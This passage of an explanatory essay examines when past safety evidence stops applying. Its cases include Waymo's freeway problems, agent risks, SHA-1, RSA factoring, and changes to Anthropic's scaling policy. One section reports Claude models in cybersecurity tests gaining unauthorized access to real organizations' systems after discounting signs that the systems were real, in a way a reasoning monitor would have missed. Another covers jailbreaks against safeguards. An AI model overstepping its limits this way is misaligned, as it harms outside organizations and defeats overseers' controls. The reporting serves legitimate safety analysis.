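The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage there. Outsiders can reproduce the results, but they have to rely on Waymo for its mileage. *Waymo's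 driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurers' road safety institute (IIHS), notes that companies don't have to report the miles they drive.

The comparison covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which gets much snow. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles to compare. It combines all of Waymo's software and hardware versions. The company says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

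Waymo has since moved beyond those conditions. By November it was operating in 15 US cities. It also offered freeway rides in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It is also introducing a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the Ojai in November 2025, along with a larger territory that includes San Diego and Sacramento.

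The published data give some reason to think Waymo's safety record will carry over to new cities. Among human drivers, the rate of injury crashes varies from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five cities. If Waymo's safety depended heavily on knowing particular streets, we would expect larger differences. But data from five warm American cities are limited evidence about how it will perform in a snowy one, or in London and Tokyo, where Waymo also plans to operate.

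### Freeways, floods and school buses

Waymo's expansion onto freeways has gone badly, though Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that people had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for driverless cars. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

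The problem continued after the recall. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide and issued another recall, and in late November it was still working on a remedy. The company said the incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

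Other problems arose on ordinary roads. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated the software. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Two federal agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A second November recall concerned how the cars respond to police directing traffic by hand.

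Waymo's response to flooding was faster. On 20 April 2026 an empty car encountered a flooded road that it could not cross. The same day, according to NHTSA, Waymo began to bar its cars from driving in conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It issued a formal recall while it worked on a permanent fix. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it can narrow a safety claim to match the evidence within hours, which is harder for a manufacturer that has sold its cars to the public.

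A crash comparison would miss most of these faults. A car that illegally passes a school bus doesn't add to the crash count unless it hits someone, just as damaged seals on the space shuttle did not count against its record of safe returns. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore compatible with California's finding of an imminent hazard.

### Does Waymo's evidence carry over?

Waymo approves each new version of its system through a safety framework and a safety case, then uses crash data to check whether that process worked. Waymo believes good results build confidence that the same process will produce similar results in new places, but it does not argue that a good record on one kind of road proves its cars are safe on another. It also expands in stages, testing first on closed courses and then on public roads.

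This argument is stronger than one based on resemblance, and the steady crash rate across five cities supports it. But Waymo also used this process to approve freeway driving, the restrictions that failed to keep cars out of construction zones, and a school-bus fix that may not have worked. So confidence in the process should probably be high for surface streets in cities like the first five, and lower for freeways until Waymo publishes a comparison for them.

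Some of the critics' objections are weaker than others. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, points out that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Waymo correctly replies that the precision of its comparison depends on the number of crashes and the size of the difference, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview a fixed share of the population. The group has also argued that robotaxis often carry nobody who could be injured. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that its airbags fire even when the car is empty.

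The critics have a better case about where the miles were driven. A sample of surface-street driving contains no freeway driving, however large it is. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the service spreads, the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for.

### From chatbot to agent

AI developers can move a model into new surroundings much faster than Waymo can move a car. The same model can run a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent that browses the web, uses software tools and works for hours without supervision. Three changes weaken the evidence from chatbot tests.

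**Web access** exposes the model to text written by strangers, some of whom want to mislead it, whereas in a test of a chatbot the testers usually write the inputs.

Giving a model tools removes a check that people may not have thought of as a safeguard. If a chatbot gives a bad command, a person has to read it and decide to run it, but an agent with tools can run the command itself. Like the Therac-20's interlocks, the person keeps many of the model's errors from doing harm. A low rate of harm among chatbot users may therefore be due in large part to the users catching errors.

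**Long tasks** give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others. An agent that takes one action will almost certainly cause no harm, but over 1,000 actions the chance of at least one harmful action is 63%. Real errors aren't independent, and a careful agent may correct its own mistakes. But long tasks also create situations that never arise in a short conversation. After ten hours of work, an agent may find that it can't finish the job within the rules and must either stop or look for a way around them.

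Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests don't cover that choice, because the original request may be acceptable. Developers also test agents, but those tests may differ from real use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said after the summer's incidents that published evaluations may not have represented where models were actually used.

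### Sealed tests with an open connection

Some of those incidents happened because an assumption about the test environment was false. In cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic asks its Claude models to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It turns off the filters and monitoring that protect its released products to find out what the models can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment here meant that the models could not reach the outside world.

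In some exercises built by an outside partner, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company had noticed. In four incidents, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The incidents involved seven test runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, and four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and a research model that Anthropic uses internally.

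Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test. Two days later Anthropic began a review of 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and soon found three incidents, the earliest from April. The AI agents that searched for the relevant transcripts missed some, including those of the January case. Staff found that fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation.

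Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It provides much better evidence than the July search did, although a Claude model again did much of the checking. For at least six months after the first known incident, people had still relied on the tests being sealed. Anthropic contacted the organizations affected by the first three incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

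Several layers of protection depended on the same false assumption, that the tests were sealed. Anthropic had left the filters off because of it. The models had instructions stating it, and their written reasoning often treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. As with the two identical units on Ariane 5, adding layers helps much less when one mistake can defeat them all.

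In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information. It later revised that explanation. Its researchers concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. When the researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the connection therefore removes the immediate danger but leaves this tendency, which could matter wherever a model has legitimate internet access.

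Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. It found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour on real systems. Its tests before release did not reveal the problem because none of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that could not be solved within bounds.

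The partner's faulty environments may never have been sealed, so the claim that they were may have been baseless from the start. The wider practice of running such tests with little monitoring seems instead to have become outdated as models became more capable. When Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, a model that found an open connection could probably have done much less with it than current models could. Anthropic now says that test environments need the same security as any other system that runs its models.

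### A check for old evidence

A reader can compare old evidence with a new use in four steps:

1. List the conditions under which the testers gathered the evidence. The methods section or the stated scope usually gives most of them.
2. Write the conditions of the new use next to them.
3. Mark each condition as holding, changed or unknown.
4. For each condition that has changed or is unknown, look for evidence that the difference doesn't matter. If there is none, treat the safety claim as unsupported for the new use.

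Suppose Waymo reopens its freeway service, and a passenger in a snowy city where it has just started operating books a freeway trip in an Ojai. Applied to the published crash comparison, the check gives this result:

| When Waymo gathered the evidence | The passenger's trip | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface streets | Freeway | No |
| Five areas with little snow | A new city, in snow | No |
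| All vehicle and software versions combined | A new vehicle with recent software | Unknown |
| Human crash rates from the same counties | Human crash rates from elsewhere | No |
| No human driver in the car | No human driver in the car | Yes |

The trip might be safer than one with a human driver, but the crash comparison is not good evidence either way. To show that the trip is safe, Waymo would need to rely on its safety case and its tests on similar roads.

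This check can miss a condition that nobody thought to write down. A careful list for the Therac-20's software might have left out the interlocks, because they were not part of the software. It helps to ask what else was preventing harm when the evidence was gathered. At the shop that uses Osprey, for example, a staff member approved every refund until June.

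## When attackers and their methods improve

In September 2014, on the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators, one member warned that unmaintained systems become more vulnerable with time. Another replied that this was impossible because unchanged code can't develop new flaws, though more people may learn about the old ones.

A safety claim covers the threats considered as well as the code. Attackers share tools, read each other's work and buy faster computers, so a claim about what they can do may no longer be justified, even if the product and its use haven't changed. Cryptography has some of the best-documented cases, because designers state in numbers how much work an attack should take, and anyone who finds an attack that takes less work can publish it.

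### The long retirement of SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, its hash. SHA-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 1995, produces a 160-bit hash. When people sign a document digitally, their software signs the hash. An attacker who can make two documents with the same hash can therefore get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a ruinous one. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision.

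Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. The safety claim was that finding one would take too much computation to be practical. Someone who hashes n files has about n²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with a chance of 1 in 2¹⁶⁰. A match becomes likely once n reaches roughly 2⁸⁰, so an attacker with no better method would need about that many operations.

In February 2005, Wang, Yin and Yu began circulating a method for finding a SHA-1 collision in fewer than 2⁶⁹ operations, about 2,000 times less work than brute force (*Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, 2005). They did not run the full attack, but they found a real collision in a version of SHA-1 cut from 80 steps to 58. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that month that the result "pretty much puts a bullet into SHA-1" for digital signatures (*SHA-1 Broken*).

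NIST responded in March 2006 by telling US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use newer hash functions instead after 2010. In 2012 and 2015, it again told agencies to stop.

| Date | Event | Time since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Researchers describe an attack needing 2⁶⁹ operations | – |
| March 2006 | NIST tells agencies to move signatures to newer functions | 1 year |
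| 2011 | NIST officially deprecates SHA-1 | 6 years |
| 2014 | Google's Chrome team announces a gradual phase-out | 9 years |
| February 2017 | Researchers publish the first real collision | 12 years |
| December 2022 | NIST sets a final date | Nearly 18 years |
| 31 December 2030 | NIST's deadline for the remaining uses | Nearly 26 years |

The 2017 collision was a pair of PDF files with different contents and the same hash. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) estimated that finding it took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics processor (GPU). That was about 1/64 of the work estimated in 2005.

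Many companies still used SHA-1 that year to sign documents and website certificates. According to *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, a key reason was that finding a collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. The companies were relying on the fact that nobody had published a collision, which was true but gave little indication of how fast the cost of an attack was falling. If replacing a hash function takes eight years and an attack will become affordable in five, a company that starts today will be exposed for three years, while one that waits for a public demonstration will be exposed for all eight.

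The lag depends on the use. For signatures it was at least 12 years, from the 2005 paper to the collision in 2017, when many companies had still not switched. The full 26 years would overstate the lag, because some uses of SHA-1 don't depend on collisions being hard to find. HMAC, for example, checks that a message came from someone who holds a shared secret key. Schneier exempted it in 2005, and NIST continued to allow it. People who kept SHA-1 for HMAC were relying on a different claim, which the 2005 attack did not affect.

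By 2022 NIST judged that attacks on SHA-1 in other applications had become increasingly severe, and it decided to retire the function altogether. After 2030 the federal government will not buy encryption modules that still contain SHA-1. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to remove it, but NIST cannot switch off the copies already running elsewhere, so some private use will probably continue after the planned end of official use in 2030.

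### Two factoring records in sixteen days

The security of RSA, which people use for both encryption and signatures, depends on the difficulty of factoring. A public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can break the key. Researchers track progress in factoring with a set of challenge numbers, some named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits.

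| Challenge number | Size | Date factored |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 bits | December 2009 |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 |

The record for the largest RSA number factored rose by 61 bits in the decade to 2020, then by 67 bits in just over two weeks. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 with help from the company's coding agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored RSA-896 with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Neither result needed new mathematics. The agents adapted existing software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

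Factoring RSA-250, the 2020 record, took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines and several months, according to Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026).

A standard formula gives a rough idea of what follows for keys in actual use. The work needed to factor a number N with the best published method for ordinary computers grows approximately as

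exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

By this formula, a 1024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, so factoring one would take about 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs could finish in about a month. The formula doesn't account for practical obstacles such as memory, but the result fits Weis's view, as reported by Ivezic, that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large GPU fleets. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found ways to make attacks on these keys even cheaper (Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

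The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the 2048-bit keys now in standard use are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, and that factoring one would take roughly a trillion GPU-years. Better engineering alone won't close that gap. But the estimate holds only if nobody finds a fundamentally faster method or builds a large enough quantum computer. The 2005 paper on SHA-1 presented a faster method of this kind.

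An attacker can also copy an encrypted file today and keep it until the key becomes breakable, a problem that signatures mostly avoid. A company that encrypts medical records therefore needs the encryption to stay secure for as long as the records must stay private. Replacing the key later won't protect copies that someone has already taken.

### Why HAWK was gone in a day

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic published an attack on 28 July 2026 that effectively halved its key strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that earlier researchers had proved that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack if anyone could find it efficiently. Claude Mythos Preview found an efficient way to do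 this in about 60 hours, using $100,000 of computing, under the direction of someone who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and the designers could have restored their strength by doubling the key size. But small keys were much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it the next day, as Ivezic reports.

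Most of the difference from SHA-1 comes from how many people would have had to change something. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could end its candidacy by themselves, and its withdrawal broke no products. SHA-1 was in almost all commercial security systems, as Wang and colleagues noted in 2005. Nobody had the power to end its use, because each system had its own owner, who had to pay for the change and could not safely drop SHA-1 while customers' older software still required it.

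The evidence against HAWK was also harder to dispute. Anthropic released code that ran the attack, while for 12 years the case against SHA-1 rested on calculations about an attack that nobody had carried out in full. And a candidate in a competition still has to show that it should be chosen, so serious doubt is enough to eliminate it, whereas a standard already in use tends to stay until someone proves that it must be withdrawn.

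The single day makes the response look faster than it was. Anthropic had told the designers privately in June, so they had at least four weeks to check the attack and decide what to do. If HAWK had been in browsers and bank cards for ten years, the same attack would probably have begun a slow retirement like SHA-1's, especially since the larger keys were still impractical to break.

Anthropic said in July that the attack was specific to HAWK and did not affect lattice-based cryptography in general, the family HAWK belongs to. That statement does not extend to later attacks. By the end of November, CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses reports of broken encryption, had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. Around the same time, Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* that a US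 government source considered the company's latest work theoretical, and that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai did not expect it to threaten today's encryption.

### The honeymoon effect

Few products come with a numerical estimate of how much work an attack should take. People judge the security of most software partly by whether anyone has reported a flaw, and new software often looks secure by that measure. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined how much an early period without reported flaws reveals about a product's security.

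Researchers collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They matched these with more than 30,000 exploitable flaws disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first disclosed flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second.

Clark and colleagues found that software often has a quiet period after release before its first security flaw is found, which they named the honeymoon. In 62% of versions, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait from the first to the second. The median version went 110 days before its first flaw, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases. This pattern differs from that of ordinary bugs, which users tend to find fastest just after a release because they run into the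 obvious ones at once.

Their explanation is that attackers need time to learn a new system. The age of the flaws supports this. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a version also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unnoticed through at least one release. The honeymoon ratio was also nearly twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in inherited code, which attackers had had time to study. Engineers often reuse old code because it has proved reliable over time, but this evidence suggests that reuse can also give attackers a head start.

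The effect is real but modest. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all versions, so 62% is only 12 points above chance. The figure was 50% in 2001 and 49% in 2004. The 700 versions aren't independent, since many share code and flaws. Slow adoption could produce the same pattern, because few people examine a program that hardly anyone has installed. Clark and colleagues add that a first discovery may attract other attackers, which would shorten the second wait.

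Under all of these explanations, a short clean record is weak evidence that a new product is safe. Suppose half of new products have a serious flaw, and a flawed product has a 50% chance of showing no problems for 110 days. A product that shows no problems in that time has a 67% chance of being sound, up only from 50%. In the λ and μ model, μ is low at first and rises as attackers learn, so the early months of a clean record are weaker evidence than the later ones.

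### Old software under new scrutiny

AI has since made it much quicker to become familiar with someone else's code. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026).

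One of the affected products was PHP, a programming language from the 1990s that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, December 2026). Five days after the fixes, the only known successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026). Some large organizations had reduced their reliance on PHP before anyone reported serious harm.

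VulnCheck also found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so most flaws are not emergencies. But if that share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in all of 2025. The 2026 share may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws disclosed in the autumn, and defenders don't detect every attack.

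More encouragingly, the flaws were already there, and owners can fix those that friendly researchers find first. Whether the surge in discoveries leaves users safer depends on how quickly developers write fixes and customers install them. So far, fixes are well behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, with 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Until a fix arrives, users are relying on code that someone knows to be faulty, and on attackers not repeating the search with a similar model.

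### How strong are the safeguards on AI models?

The UK's AI Security Institute has experts attack the safeguards on AI models before and after their release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it measures a safeguard's strength partly by how long the experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests.

It took about 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours with a model released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly when a developer works on them. A poor safety reputation can therefore be out of date too. Someone who remembers how easily people tricked the chatbots of 2023 may now underrate the best-protected models.

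The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Protection varied widely by developer and type of request, so a strong result on biology doesn't show that the same model resists jailbreaks aimed at fraud.

Seven hours is also how long a skilled team took to discover an attack at the time of the test. Once an attack is published, other people can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it. New safeguards may also have a honeymoon while attackers learn how they work. If so, experts who return to the same filter after a few months of practice could beat it faster. AI agents might eventually search for attacks too. The attack on HAWK suggests how far a model can reduce the need for specialist knowledge, though it doesn't show that models are equally good at defeating safeguards. If they become that good, hours of expert time will be a poor measure of how hard an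 attack is to carry out.

Safeguards can also become stronger between tests, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for new attacks, retrain its filters and ban accounts. A claim about a safeguard's strength should state the version, the date, and the skill, tools and time the testers had, so that readers can tell whether today's attackers resemble the testers.

### When an unchanged model can do more

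Many safety claims about AI depend on a model being unable to do something, such as plan a large cyberattack without expert help. Such a claim can fail even if the model's parameters never change, because people get better at drawing out what the model can do.

For example, in the work behind Anthropic's second cryptography result of July 2026, researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model wouldn't seriously try, and it reported that there was nothing easy to find. An evaluator who stopped there would have recorded that it could not do the task. Instead, a researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the software that organized its own work to search for new ideas.

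The model then found the central idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. This took a few more messages of encouragement, three days of work on a harder target and several hundred million tokens (the units of text that models process). The attack works only on a weakened AES with seven of its ten rounds, and even there it is far from practical, so no one's data is at risk. But the same model went from no result to a publishable one without further training; it needed better instructions, more computing time and a persistent researcher.

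More attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, and the user can check each answer automatically. A tester who allows one attempt will almost always record a failure. A user who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. As computing gets cheaper, more users can afford that many.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK institute's researchers measured how extra computing affects models' performance on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and they saw no sign of a plateau. A user needs more money but no special skill to make this change.

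Better elicitation can't bring every task within a model's reach, and gains on one kind of problem may not carry over to another. Developers can also allow for later improvements, as the safety-case sketch does by including a margin for a year of better prompting and tools. That margin has to be a guess, because it covers techniques nobody has invented yet.

Mistakes in that guess matter most for open-weight models. If users of a hosted model find a way to use it for dangerous work, the developer can see some of the attempts, tighten the filters, limit spending or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can combine them with every later improvement in prompting, tools and training, and can train away the refusals in private, and no one can recall the copies. A safety claim about an open-weight model therefore has to cover the methods people will have for as long as the model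 is worth using.

Developers can test for some of this in advance. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even this version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "high" risk in both areas. This kind of test provides much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it imitates what a capable attacker would do, but it still shows only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with the methods of 2025.

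Defenders of open release reply that an old model adds little danger once newer ones can do more. By the time someone works out how to get dangerous help from a 2025 model, an attacker could probably get better help from a 2026 one. This is often true, and a good reason not to panic over every new technique. But if the newer model is hosted, its developer may be able to block the request, while the old one will run on the attacker's own machine, where nobody else monitors it. If the newer model is also open, the comparison is between two open releases, and both may have become more dangerous than their developers expected.

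## When the company behind the system changes

Suppose Osprey's developer announces a successor for next spring. The shop can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so its manager judges the developer instead. She signs the contract early because she remembers that the developer published its test results, promised to hold back any model it couldn't make safe, and had little reason to break that promise.

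Her reasoning is often good, because people who checked one model carefully will probably check the next one carefully too. But she is assuming that the developer was careful, that its promises still stand, and that it still has similar reasons to keep them. Any of these can stop being true even if none of the models change. A company can rewrite its policies, lose its safety staff or sell shares to the public without changing its name.

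Anthropic is the most useful case because it has built so much of its reputation on safety and because successive versions of its safety framework are public.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. At the third level, for example, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists would probably be unable to steal the model.

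In that first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to protect them. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also stated that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

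Later versions changed what would happen if the safeguards weren't ready:

| Version | If the required safeguards weren't ready | Allowance for what others do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use temporary measures; if those fail, withdraw the model. Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | May lower the safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
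| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Many of the stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

The allowance in the middle row dates from version 2.0 (October 2024). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) puts it in a footnote on the thirteenth page. Anthropic could use it only if the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world, and would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The summary at the front still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment was unconditional.

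### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and said that parts of the original plan had worked. It said the policy had pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the rest.

One was that the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Finally,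 a single company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for the highest levels. The research institute RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on the argument that a pause by one company could leave the world in more danger, because the total risk from AI depends on every leading developer. On this argument, if the most careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the less careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

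The argument is serious, but it was already available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. The main change since then was in Anthropic's estimate of how others would behave. The argument also seems to permit almost anything, since a company in a race can nearly always point to a less careful rival.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

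### Honest revision or broken promise?

The think tank GovAI published one of the more careful assessments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was rather negative but that they became more positive as they studied the details. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and stopped when the promise required it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and explain why.

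They also describe a problem with the old policy that its defenders tended to overlook. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The policy's strictness could therefore make the evidence that Anthropic was following it less reliable.

Williams and Freund, by contrast, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old approach, it started from strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals had weak ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. They also argue that if competition really is the obstacle, Anthropic should be lobbying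 harder for regulation than it has been.

The charge of a broken promise rests partly on what Anthropic employees said about the policy, as well as on its text. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their statements from earlier years. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear, and quoted the commitment back at him. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them. Hubinger replies that he said only that the policy drew clear lines, never that they would stay the same.

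Habryka nevertheless thinks that dropping the policy was right, because it was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He thanks the company for admitting the change in advance but thinks it should still lose some trust, because people had made decisions based on the promise. This seems fair. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so it broke no rule of its own. But it had benefited from people believing the commitment was firmer than it was, and, as Williams and Freund note, it did not correct them.

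The February change removed a reason to expect restraint with later models, but it did not make any existing model more dangerous. The shop could therefore have kept using the same Claude model in March with as much justification as in January. People who had taken a job at Anthropic, or defended the company to legislators, because they expected it to stop if necessary had more to reconsider.

### Was the earlier conduct careful?

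Anthropic's record before February is mixed. In May 2025 it switched on its third-level safeguards without being certain that its models needed them, which is what a careful company would do. But its nearly year-long lapse in filtering contractors' chats began the same month.

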